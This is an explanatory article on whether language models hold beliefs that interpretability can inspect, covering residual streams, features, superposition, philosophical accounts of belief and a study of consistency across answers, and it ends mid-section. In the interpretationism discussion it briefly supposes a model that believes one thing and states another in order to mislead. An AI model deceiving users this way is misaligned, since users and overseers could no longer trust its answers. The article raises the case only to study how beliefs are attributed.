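# Do language models hold beliefs that can be inspected? What interpretability shows about concepts and facts in their weights

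## How a language model stores what it has learned

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each piece of text that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, most of which use a design called the transformer, introduced in 2017. Developers choose the design and the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts its training text well. Nobody enters facts one by one. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers don't need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and almost never do.

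A model trained this way will still complete a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge correctly, describe the bridge in several languages and correct a user who puts it in Los Angeles. People naturally say that such a model knows, or believes, that the bridge is in San Francisco. Interpretability, the field that examines the insides of these models, lets researchers investigate whether anything in them fits that description.

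### From a prompt to a prediction

Take the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary; here one may assume six tokens, one for each word. A large table called the embedding supplies a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each token. To give an idea of the scale, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an open model whose vectors are 2,688 numbers long and which has 31,749,975,232 parameters in total. (Some of its layers use a different mechanism from the one described below, but the sizes serve as an illustration.)

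From this point on the model keeps one running vector for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer of a transformer computes two things from it, an attention output and a feed-forward output, and adds both back in:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. At any depth, the vector in the stream is the sum of the starting embedding and everything the layers have added so far.

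Attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. At the last token, "in", each head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for every token up to that point. These comparisons give each token a weight, and the weights sum to one. The head then uses the weights to average the tokens' value vectors and adds the result to the vector at "in". Without attention, the prediction could depend only on the word "in".

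The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers (often four times as long), replaces the negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The output is W₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the incoming vector, ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are parameters. Newer models use variants of ReLU. The numbers in the longer list are the model's neurons.

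After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at "in" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. A competent model gives "San" a large share of the probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) proposes that models complete sentences like the one about the bridge's location in two steps. Earlier layers add associated attributes to the vectors at the subject's tokens (here "Golden Gate Bridge"), and attention heads later extract the attribute needed to complete the sentence. Two measurements support this. At the point of extraction, the correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's vector pointed to, but first in the output of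 the attention step, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked token. And when the experimenters replaced the subject's vectors with versions from early layers, successful extractions fell by up to 50%. On this account, the model produces the fact using at least two sets of weights together, neither of which holds it alone.

A model's correct answer can rest partly on how often one token follows another. A transformer with no layers has only an embedding and an unembedding matrix, and the best these can do is approximate that statistic. Elhage and colleagues note that the same direct path exists in full-sized models, where it seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". One cannot tell from the answer alone how much it depends on this path.

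### Text, activations and weights

Discussions of what a model believes often run together three different things: text, activations and weights.

Some of what people point to as a model's beliefs is text outside its weights. The company that runs a chat service usually places a system prompt, a set of instructions, ahead of the user's message. Developers also publish the principles they want their models to follow. Anyone with access to these documents can read their claims, but a system prompt is an input to the model, and a statement of principles describes what the developer is aiming for. A system prompt that puts the Golden Gate Bridge in Oakland may well lead the model to answer "Oakland" for the length of a conversation, but it doesn't change the weights. A statement of principles affects a model only if someone includes it in the prompt or uses it in training, and someone still has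 to check whether the training worked.

Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes a text, so they change with the prompt. All the vectors in the walk-through above are activations. With six tokens and a vector of 2,688 numbers for each, the residual stream alone contains 16,128 numbers after each layer.

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. They make up the embedding table and the matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next unless someone trains or edits the model further. Anything a model contributes to a conversation beyond the text it is given must come from its weights.

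By contrast, a database of landmarks might have a row reading "Golden Gate Bridge; location; San Francisco". Its owner can list all the rows, delete this one and confirm that the others have not changed. Expert systems, programs that reason from explicit rules, are also easy to inspect and edit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions MYCIN, a 1970s medical expert system with a component for explaining its decisions. Such a system can display the rule it has just applied.

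Nothing in a language model plainly corresponds to the row or the rule. The embedding is a lookup table, but it has one row per token, and a row for "Bridge" is not a statement about any bridge. The remaining weights are unlabeled, and the same weights help process many unrelated texts. The 31.7-billion-parameter model mentioned above uses only some of its parameters at a time to save computation, but about 3.3 billion still take part in processing each token. To delete the fact about the bridge, an engineer would have to find a change to some of these numbers that removes one answer without affecting countless others, and would have no list to check the result against.

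A language model's weights could contain entries even though none are visible. An encrypted database also looks like a meaningless mass of numbers, yet it contains rows. But somebody chose the database's format and holds the key, while nobody designed the way a language model stores what it has learned. Whether the model has a format that people could learn to read is an empirical question, and most attempts to answer it begin with the geometry of activations.

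### Directions, features and neurons

A vector of 2,688 numbers is a point in a space of 2,688 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. The dot product of an activation with a direction, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, measures how far the activation extends along that direction. If this number is high whenever a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge and close to zero otherwise, the direction is a candidate for the model's representation of the bridge.

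Researchers call such a representation a feature, meaning a pattern of activation, usually a direction, that corresponds to one concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, whether or not humans have a word for it. They also require a feature to affect the model's behaviour, not just correlate with a concept, so strengthening or suppressing it must change the output in a way that matches the concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) repeats a well-known example that uses vectors for single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is close to "queen".

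The idea that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, any activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and there are known exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that found days, months and years arranged in circles in two-dimensional planes. Altering those planes changed the model's answers on two simple tasks.

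Neurons that respond to exactly one concept seem to be rare in language models. Most neurons that researchers have examined are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. If every neuron did respond to exactly one concept, researchers could read a model by labelling its neurons, though this would take a long time. Single neurons still seem the obvious place to search for features, because the feed-forward layer applies its threshold to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes special there. The residual stream has no special axes, since one could rotate it, adjust the matrices around it to match, and obtain a model with identical behaviour.

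Whether a neuron responds to one concept or several can depend on how an observer counts concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in the human brain, which also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow. The two actresses starred in the same sitcom, so an observer could count two concepts here, or one.

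### Superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, one explanation of polysemantic neurons, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Under this hypothesis, networks take advantage of the fact that any one passage involves few of the enormous number of concepts that text can involve.

A small example shows how the arithmetic works. Take a space of two dimensions and three features, with directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees to one another:

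w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If the first feature is active with strength 1 and the other two are absent, the activation is (1, 0). Reading along w₁ correctly gives 1, but reading along w₂ or w₃ gives −0.5, although neither of those features is present. This false signal is called interference. The threshold turns negative numbers into zero, so it removes the interference, and the three readings become 1, 0 and 0. Three features now fit into two dimensions without error, as long as only one is active at a time. The table shows what happens when more than one is active.

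| Active features, each at strength 1 | Activation | Readings along w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features active, the method still picks out the right two but reports them at half their strength. With all three active, the directions cancel, and no method could distinguish the result from an activation with no features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same triangle for colours, with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red and a medium salmon, which mixes all three, land on the same point. If at most two of the three features can be active at once, every point corresponds to a single colour. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which means that features are absent most of the time.

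Recovering a feature also depends on whether the readout applies a threshold. Shi and colleagues study an even smaller case, two features that point in opposite directions along a single line. As the features become rarer, a readout with a threshold recovers both almost perfectly, but the best readout without one never accounts for more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are. A purely linear test of a real model can therefore score badly on information that is present in the activations.

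Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When a network had two dimensions for five features, and the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it kept more of them in overlapping directions. Networks without the threshold never did this. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement is the triangle above.

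Larger spaces can hold many more directions with little overlap than the plane can. A known mathematical bound gives the lowest possible value for the largest overlap between any two directions in a set. For three directions in two dimensions, it is 0.5, as in the triangle. For 100,000 directions in 2,688 dimensions, it is about 0.02. Real networks may not come close to the bound, but it allows for a great many features with little interference between any two.

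Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and researchers were still disputing it in 2026. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, since they can arise without superposition. In the simplest case, given by Shi and colleagues, a network stores two features at right angles, one per neuron. If the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions still do not overlap and no information is lost. If superposition occurs on a large scale, the natural response is to look for the overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders are networks designed to do this by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

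### Concepts and statements

A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would indicate that a text relates to the bridge. It would presumably be active on both "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco" and "The Golden Gate Bridge is in Oakland". A proposition is what a statement says, and it can be true or false. Even a complete dictionary of a model's concepts would not show which propositions the model accepts.

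Whether language models hold beliefs that people can inspect therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether a model explicitly represents what it takes to be true, so that an investigator could find the statement about San Francisco inside it and see that it has a different status from the one about Oakland. The second is how much anyone can read of the concepts spread through the model's weights. Being able to read the concepts would help answer the first question but would not settle it. Both questions are also harder to answer for weights than for activations. Activations show what a model computes on the prompts somebody thought to try, whereas an inventory of everything it has learned would have to cover the prompts nobody has tried.

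## What it would take for a model to have a belief

A direction in a model that is active whenever a text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge is, at most, a concept of the bridge. A belief about the bridge requires much more. How much more depends on the philosophical account of belief, and the accounts disagree about whether a belief requires anything inside the model that an investigator could find.

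### From the concept to the belief

A concept of the Golden Gate Bridge lets a model treat the bridge's English name, its Spanish name and the phrase "the orange suspension bridge at the mouth of the bay" as referring to the same thing. A concept is neither true nor false, and having this one doesn't commit the model to any claim about where the bridge is.

If a model associates the Golden Gate Bridge with San Francisco, a mention of one makes it more likely to produce the other. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the simple example of a model that has learned to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". A model could use such an association to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in" correctly, but the association doesn't specify how the bridge and the city are related. People also associate the bridge with Alcatraz, though it isn't located there.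 The false sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is not in San Francisco" contains the same associated words as the true one.

The proposition that the bridge is in San Francisco combines the concepts in a specific way, so it can be true or false. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) shows why a list of active concepts isn't enough to identify a proposition. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

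A model can represent a proposition without believing it. If a user asks for a story in which the Golden Gate Bridge is in Oakland, a model that writes it well presumably represents that proposition throughout without accepting it. Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude, meaning a stance towards a proposition. Desire, intention and supposition are others. Credence is the graded version of belief. A person with a credence of 0.25 in rain today gives it a one in four chance. The attitude matters as much as the content because, as Chalmers points out, a system that believes lenders often refuse loans to some group is very different from one that has this as its goal.

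### Standing and occurrent, explicit and implicit

A person who believes that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco still believes it while asleep. Philosophers call this a standing, or dispositional, belief. The belief is occurrent when the person is using it, for example to give a tourist directions. Chalmers applies this distinction to neural networks, where the weights would encode standing attitudes and the activations would encode occurrent ones.

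The mapping fits well in one respect, because only the weights carry over from one conversation to the next. It fits less well when a system prompt places the bridge in Oakland. The resulting state lasts longer than a passing thought but disappears when the conversation ends, so it doesn't clearly belong in either category. Activations also include much that nobody would call an occurrent belief, such as the content of the Oakland story while the model is writing it.

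Representations can also be explicit or implicit. A system represents a proposition explicitly if it has a distinct state with that content that its other processes can use, such as a database row giving the bridge's location. It represents a proposition implicitly if it has no such state but its other states lead it to behave as though the proposition were true. For example, most people who know where the bridge is would immediately deny that it is in Nebraska, though few have ever thought about it. Chalmers notes that a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which gives it infinitely many standing beliefs. A finite set of weights could not store them all separately, so a model with any standing beliefs must hold most of them implicitly.

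The distinction between explicit and implicit beliefs doesn't match the one between activations and weights, because a network could in principle store a fact explicitly in a set of weights that does nothing else. If the two-step account of factual recall describes how a model produces the bridge's location, its standing belief may be implicit in the weights while the occurrent one is explicit in the activations for a few layers. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for representations with truth conditions in the activations, not in the weights.

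### Three accounts of belief

According to representationalism, which Jerry Fodor did most to develop, believing that the bridge is in San Francisco means having an internal representation with that content that functions as a belief in one's thinking. Fodor thought of these representations as sentences in a language of thought, whose parts the mind can recombine. That would explain why anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. To have the belief about the bridge, a model would need an internal state that is about the bridge's location and causes some of the model's behaviour. On Fodor's version, the state would also need sentence-like structure.

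This raises the question of what makes an internal state about anything. Millière and Buckner find that theories have converged on two conditions. The state must carry information, so that it varies reliably with the thing it represents, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. These two conditions don't explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The usual solution is to appeal to the state's function. Evolution selected it for detecting flies, so it is wrong when a bee triggers it.

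Training could give a language model's internal states functions, much as evolution gives functions to organs, but it is disputed which functions training selects for. Predicting the next token seems to select for tracking text, which isn't the same as tracking the things the text describes. Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human preferences can fill this gap, because it favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers. If they are right, a model's internal state could misrepresent the world and not just the text. Millière and Buckner describe how to test for error in the simpler case of grammar. When a model wrongly produces a plural verb after a singular subject, an investigator checks whether the model's activations represent the subject as plural, changes that part of the activations to singular, and sees whether the verb comes out right. If it does, the mistake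 probably came from a false representation rather than a later step.

Eric Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism does not require an inner sentence. On this view, believing that the bridge is in San Francisco means being disposed to do what people expect of someone who believes it. That person says so when asked, goes to San Francisco to see the bridge, concludes that it is in California, and feels surprised at a map that shows it elsewhere. Someone who has only some of these dispositions is an in-between case, and there may be no further fact about whether that person "really" believes it. A model could have many of the outward dispositions, especially if it can also book flights or plan routes. Felt surprise is harder to attribute to a model, since it seems to require consciousness. Chalmers reports that Schwitzgebel has proposed a modified notion, belief*, that leaves out consciousness.

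Interpretationism, associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, starts from how we make sense of others. Lederman and Mahowald define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They add that very simple creatures could qualify and that the view doesn't presuppose consciousness. Dennett made the idea more exact with his notion of real patterns, which Keeling and Street (2026) explain in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some groups of cells, known as gliders, move across the grid. The rules aren't written in terms of gliders, but an observer who tracks them can predict the grid with far less work than one who lists every cell. On this account, beliefs are real if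 ascribing them makes a system's behaviour easier to predict in the same way.

An interpreter has to work out a model's beliefs and desires together. A model that says the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco may believe this and want to answer truthfully, or it may believe the bridge is in Oakland and want to mislead. Only the model's wider behaviour can favour one explanation over the other, and even that may leave some choices open. For example, the bridge runs from San Francisco to Marin County, so many correct answers fit equally well with believing that it is in the city or that it has one end there.

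Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to language models. Cappelen and Dever, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, argue more directly that chatbots have beliefs. They argue that people reliably and literally describe chatbots as answering questions, and that only something with beliefs and intentions can perform the act of answering, so whatever justifies the description also justifies attributing beliefs. A sceptic can reply that a chatbot may "answer" only in the weaker sense that a telephone menu does.

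Interpretationism is often criticised for ascribing mental states too readily, and DeVita raises this objection about artificial systems in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* The extreme case is Ned Block's imaginary machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up its replies in a table of every possible exchange. Language models don't work this way. They memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Still, the example shows that a system can behave intelligently without the inner workings we would expect, and the three accounts differ on such cases.

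| Imagined model | Representationalism | Dispositionalism | Interpretationism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts as if the bridge is in San Francisco, but has no distinct internal state with that content | No belief | Belief, consciousness aside | Belief |
| Has such a state and uses it, but its answers vary erratically with the wording | Probably a belief | An in-between case | Doubtful |
| Looks up every reply in a table | No belief | Belief, if outward dispositions are enough | Belief, if behaviour is all that counts |

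Goldstein and Levinstein try to stay neutral among theories of belief by using criteria that nearly all of them share, some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have robust internal representations. They call the evidence for dispositions suggestive but indecisive, because it is unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. Interpretability research can contribute evidence on both criteria, but it bears most directly on internal representations. A committed interpretationist could accept that a model has beliefs before anyone had looked inside it.

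### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a standard for judging whether a model's internal states count as beliefs, which can be applied before philosophers agree on what a belief is. Millière and Buckner list its four criteria as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each criterion excludes a kind of state that an investigator could easily mistake for a belief.

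Accuracy means that the state should track truth. Suppose a direction in a model's activations is strongly active on "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco" and weakly active on "The Golden Gate Bridge is in Oakland", which suggests that it marks what the model takes to be true. If it is also strongly active on the false but common claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia", it may instead be responding to how often people make a claim. Accuracy has to be judged over many statements, because a state can be a belief even when it is wrong about some of them.

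Coherence requires the state to be logically and semantically consistent across related statements. Suppose an investigator converts a state into credences and gets 0.9 for "The bridge is in San Francisco" and 0.8 for "The bridge is not in San Francisco". These are incoherent because they add up to 1.7 instead of 1. A subtler failure would be a credence of 0.9 that the bridge is in San Francisco but only 0.6 that it is in California, since San Francisco is in California. A state that fails in these ways could still separate true sentences from false ones on a list of simple sentences without negation.

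Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work across domains. If one direction separates true from false statements about landmarks, but arithmetic and chemistry each need an unrelated direction, then each direction may reflect something particular to its subject, such as which place names usually occur together. An investigator who can choose a new decoder for every topic will nearly always find one that works, but it may have little to do with truth.

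Use means that the model must rely on the state to guide its output. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and imagine that its activations store only the list of moves so far. A powerful enough probe (a classifier trained on those activations) could learn the rules of Othello, work out the position and correctly report which squares are black, even though the model never represented the board. To rule this out, researchers alter the supposed representation and check whether the output changes to match. In the bridge example, an investigator would change the state that seems to locate the bridge in San Francisco so that it indicates Oakland. If the model still answered "San Francisco" and still directed drivers from Los Angeles there, the state would fail this test.

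No one's beliefs are perfectly coherent, so it makes sense to treat the criteria as matters of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein judged in 2024 that existing methods of measuring belief did not meet the standard. The criteria apply to internal states, so they suit representationalism best, and a model that failed them could still have beliefs according to interpretationism. But they fit the notion of a belief-like representation, an internal state that tracks truth and guides output as a belief would, and we can use that notion without settling what real belief is.

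Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that such a standard can show that a model has a belief. In the procedure they criticise, a researcher lists the typical functions of beliefs, desires and intentions, then classifies an internal state by which list it matches. They argue that the available tools are too fragile to support such conclusions, and that interpretability should start from behaviour. Their objection has some force against a claim based on internal evidence alone, but it is weaker against the use criterion, which already requires that an intervention change the model's behaviour in the right way.

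### Logging a system's attitudes

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. He contrasts it with conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system uses. His central challenge is thought logging, which means building a second system that takes the algorithmic facts about an AI system and lists its attitudes as they change over time. In his small chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgment, with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. A fuller log would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

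Because a system may have infinitely many standing beliefs, no log could list them all. Chalmers suggests restricting the log to occurrent attitudes, keeping only the most significant ones, or letting investigators search for attitudes that meet some condition. In the bridge example, a log would show the judgment about San Francisco when a prompt calls it up, while a query could retrieve it even when the model isn't using it. The query would come much closer to inspecting what a model believes in general, but it is harder to build.

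The project has a precedent in what philosophers call radical interpretation. In 1974, David Lewis imagined someone who knew every physical fact about a man named Karl and had to work out from them what Karl believed, wanted and meant. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to go on. Nobody has Lewis's information about a human brain, but researchers with access to a language model have nearly all of the corresponding facts, since they can read every weight and activation and rerun the model under different conditions. They lack a theory for inferring attitudes such as belief and desire from those facts. Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Existing methods mostly handle propositions that the researcher chose in advance, and they don't obviously extend to attitudes other than belief.

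Even full access to a model's computation might not be enough to determine what its states are about, because many philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's example, a person on a distant planet has the same internal states as someone on Earth, but the liquid in that planet's oceans is a different chemical, so their thoughts about "water" concern different substances. Similarly, a model's weights may not determine whether a state concerns the actual bridge or an exact replica somewhere else. Chalmers's practical solution is to describe the content in terms that don't depend on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here", which loses little explanatory power.

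Chalmers defines generalized propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind, in response to critics who might deny that a machine can have attitudes. Even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal, in a sense that is enough to explain what it does. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* uses the term quasi-belief for a related purpose. A system quasi-believes that the bridge is in San Francisco if its behaviour can be interpreted, on an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers offers the definition only for quasi-belief and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

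The term "quasi-belief" keeps a practical question, such as whether a model takes itself to be writing code for Linux, from turning into a dispute about minds. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term covers too much. ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel to him like one of degree. He thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or a belief. Chalmers suspects that this dispute is partly verbal, because there are several notions of belief and a system may satisfy only some of them. Quasi-belief is defined by behaviour, and a model can quasi-believe something whether or not any internal state corresponds to it, so the concept can't help much with inspection.

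### The objection that models only predict sequences

Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to describe current language models as having beliefs or knowledge. When someone asks a bare language model where the Golden Gate Bridge is, the model in effect predicts which words tend to come next in the kind of text people write. Knowing that "San Francisco" is a likely continuation is not the same as knowing that the bridge is in San Francisco, and on Shanahan's view the model never has the second kind of knowledge, however good its answers are.

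Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the goal of training doesn't determine how a model achieves it. Natural selection rewards reproduction, yet it has produced animals that keep track of where their food is. The text a model must predict includes travel guides, driving directions, detective stories and arguments about tolls. Keeping track of where the bridge is could be an efficient way to predict all of them, and if so, training may produce a state that does this.

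Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens because it was trained to predict them. They object that chatbots go through later stages of training, which optimise them for other things, and that the objective used to train a system does not completely describe what the system does. They conclude that researchers often have to study the trained model to learn what it can do.

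The reply removes an argument against belief but does not supply one in favour. A model can also predict text by memorising it or by relying on shallow regularities, and a model that predicts "San Francisco" from the words "Golden Gate" alone would fit Shanahan's description. Which of these a given model does, and for which facts, is an empirical question. Shanahan's argument also concerns the bare model, whereas people who talk about what ChatGPT believes usually mean the character that takes part in the conversation.

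### Who the believer would be

Suppose one model is running in two conversations at once. In the first, the system prompt places the Golden Gate Bridge in Oakland, and the model answers "Oakland" when asked where the bridge is. In the second, there is no such prompt, and it answers "San Francisco". If the believer is the model's weights, then the model either contradicts itself or believes neither answer outright and only tends to give one or the other depending on the text it is given. If each conversation has a separate believer, there is no contradiction.

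Chalmers argues that the thing people talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the record of one conversation, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware running it. The hardware fits poorly because a service may process successive messages on different machines. Jonathan Birch, whose argument Keeling and Street discuss, is more sceptical. Ten exchanges may involve ten copies of the model in ten data centres, connected only by the transcript, so he regards the lasting companion that users seem to meet as an illusion. In response, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the companion to an online shopping cart, which people consider real even though machines around the world maintain it.

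Keeling and Street add that two running copies of one model are functional duplicates. A doctor who takes over a patient with only her predecessor's notes does not continue the predecessor's mental life, but she arguably would if she had exactly his memories and dispositions. Keeling and Street concede that this answer fails when a service routes some messages to a different model. Their main reply to Birch is that the believer is a character, such as a chatbot's assistant persona, that arises in the exchange between the user and the model as each anticipates the other. They hold that this character can persist even if several models take turns producing its words.

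Keeling and Street's case that characters have minds depends on interpretationism, which they assume for the sake of argument. They compare a chatbot conversation with two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. Ascribing beliefs to the queen and the bard helps to predict the game, but we can explain it more simply and robustly by ascribing minds only to the players, so the characters don't count as having minds. Keeling and Street argue that no better explanation is available for a chatbot's character, because describing the computation is intractable and treating the conversation as the user's private pretence leaves too much unexplained. The volleyball with a painted face in the film *Cast Away* doesn't pass the same test. The argument is weakest in its comparison with the players. If a model has beliefs and goals of its own, it may play its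 character as the friend plays the queen, and the simpler explanation would again be one that ascribes no mind to the character.

Goldstein and Levinstein take claims about representation to concern primarily the language model, and claims about dispositions to act to concern the chatbot built on it. An investigator who finds a state that seems to represent the Golden Gate Bridge's location would still need to know whether it reflects the model's own view or that of a character it is playing. One test is to have the model play a San Francisco tour guide and then a detective convinced that the bridge is in Oakland. A state that indicates San Francisco in both roles would be a candidate for something the model holds across characters, while one that changes with the role would represent what the current character believes. A model good at fiction may well need both kinds of state.

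## Do a model's answers fit a single underlying belief?

If someone thinks rain is likely, that one belief explains why they put the chance of rain high, take an umbrella and turn down a bet on sunshine. Researchers can run the same check on a language model without examining its internals. They ask it many differently worded questions about one uncertain matter and see whether a single degree of belief accounts for the answers. Interpretationists think that having a belief consists of nothing more than a good enough fit. Others treat the fit as evidence about the model's dispositions, which gives interpretability researchers something definite to look for.

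### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran this check on nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model reads a short profile from a US health survey, such as that of a 70-year-old man who reports no diabetes or high blood pressure, and judges whether the person has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and predicts whether the average response will be higher in condition A than in condition B.

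For every case the model answers 16 questions, each in a prompt that sets out the whole case. Three of them ask how likely the event is: as a number between 0 and 1, as one of five probability ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for a decision. One simply asks whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 come in matched sets of three, such as these:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%;
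- decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one;
- accept or decline a bet that gains two points if the patient is sick and loses one point if not.

Anyone who only wants the best average result should treat these three as the same problem. If the gain from acting correctly, or the loss from a missed case, is r times the loss from acting wrongly, acting is better on average whenever the probability is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

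### A stated 60% and a refused bet

The study assumes that one number, z, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. It stands for the model's degree of belief that the patient is sick, and the probability that the model states varies randomly around it. For each yes-or-no decision, the chance that the model acts follows the formula

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · logit(z)

a = 1 means the model takes the action, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). Each question has its own α and β, and only z varies from patient to patient. β must be positive, so a higher z makes action more likely. The larger β is, the more abruptly the model switches from declining to acting as z rises. The switch comes where the chance of acting is one half, at logit(z) = −α/β.

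Suppose a model puts the chance of kidney disease at 60% but declines the bet at 2:1 odds. The bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so the two answers seem to contradict each other. The table applies the formula to two imaginary models, both with β = 2. One starts accepting the bet at the correct threshold of one third (α = 1.39). The other is biased against betting and starts accepting only at 75% (α = −2.20).

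| Degree of belief z | Chance of accepting, switch at 33.3% | Chance of accepting, switch at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | over 0.99 | 0.90 |

The wary model usually declines a favourable bet at 60%, but its bets still depend on z. An observer who knew its habits could predict its bets from the probabilities it states. A model that bet without any pattern, accepting bets on patients it rated at 20% and declining them on patients it rated at 90%, would be much harder to credit with a belief.

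The test is informative only if the formula is simple, because a flexible enough formula could fit any behaviour with one number. Wilder makes the general point in a blog essay, arguing that attributing beliefs to a system is informative only if its behaviour is predictable in the way a roughly rational agent's would be. A clock is perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour.

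### Strong and weak models

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. On cases they had held back, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases put in the right order (guessing scores 0.5), and by R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60% and 90%. Using two latent numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve, made almost no difference.

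They also predicted kinds of questions that they had left out of the fitting. For this they gave all the framings the same α and β and measured z against τ, the threshold that each instruction implies:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

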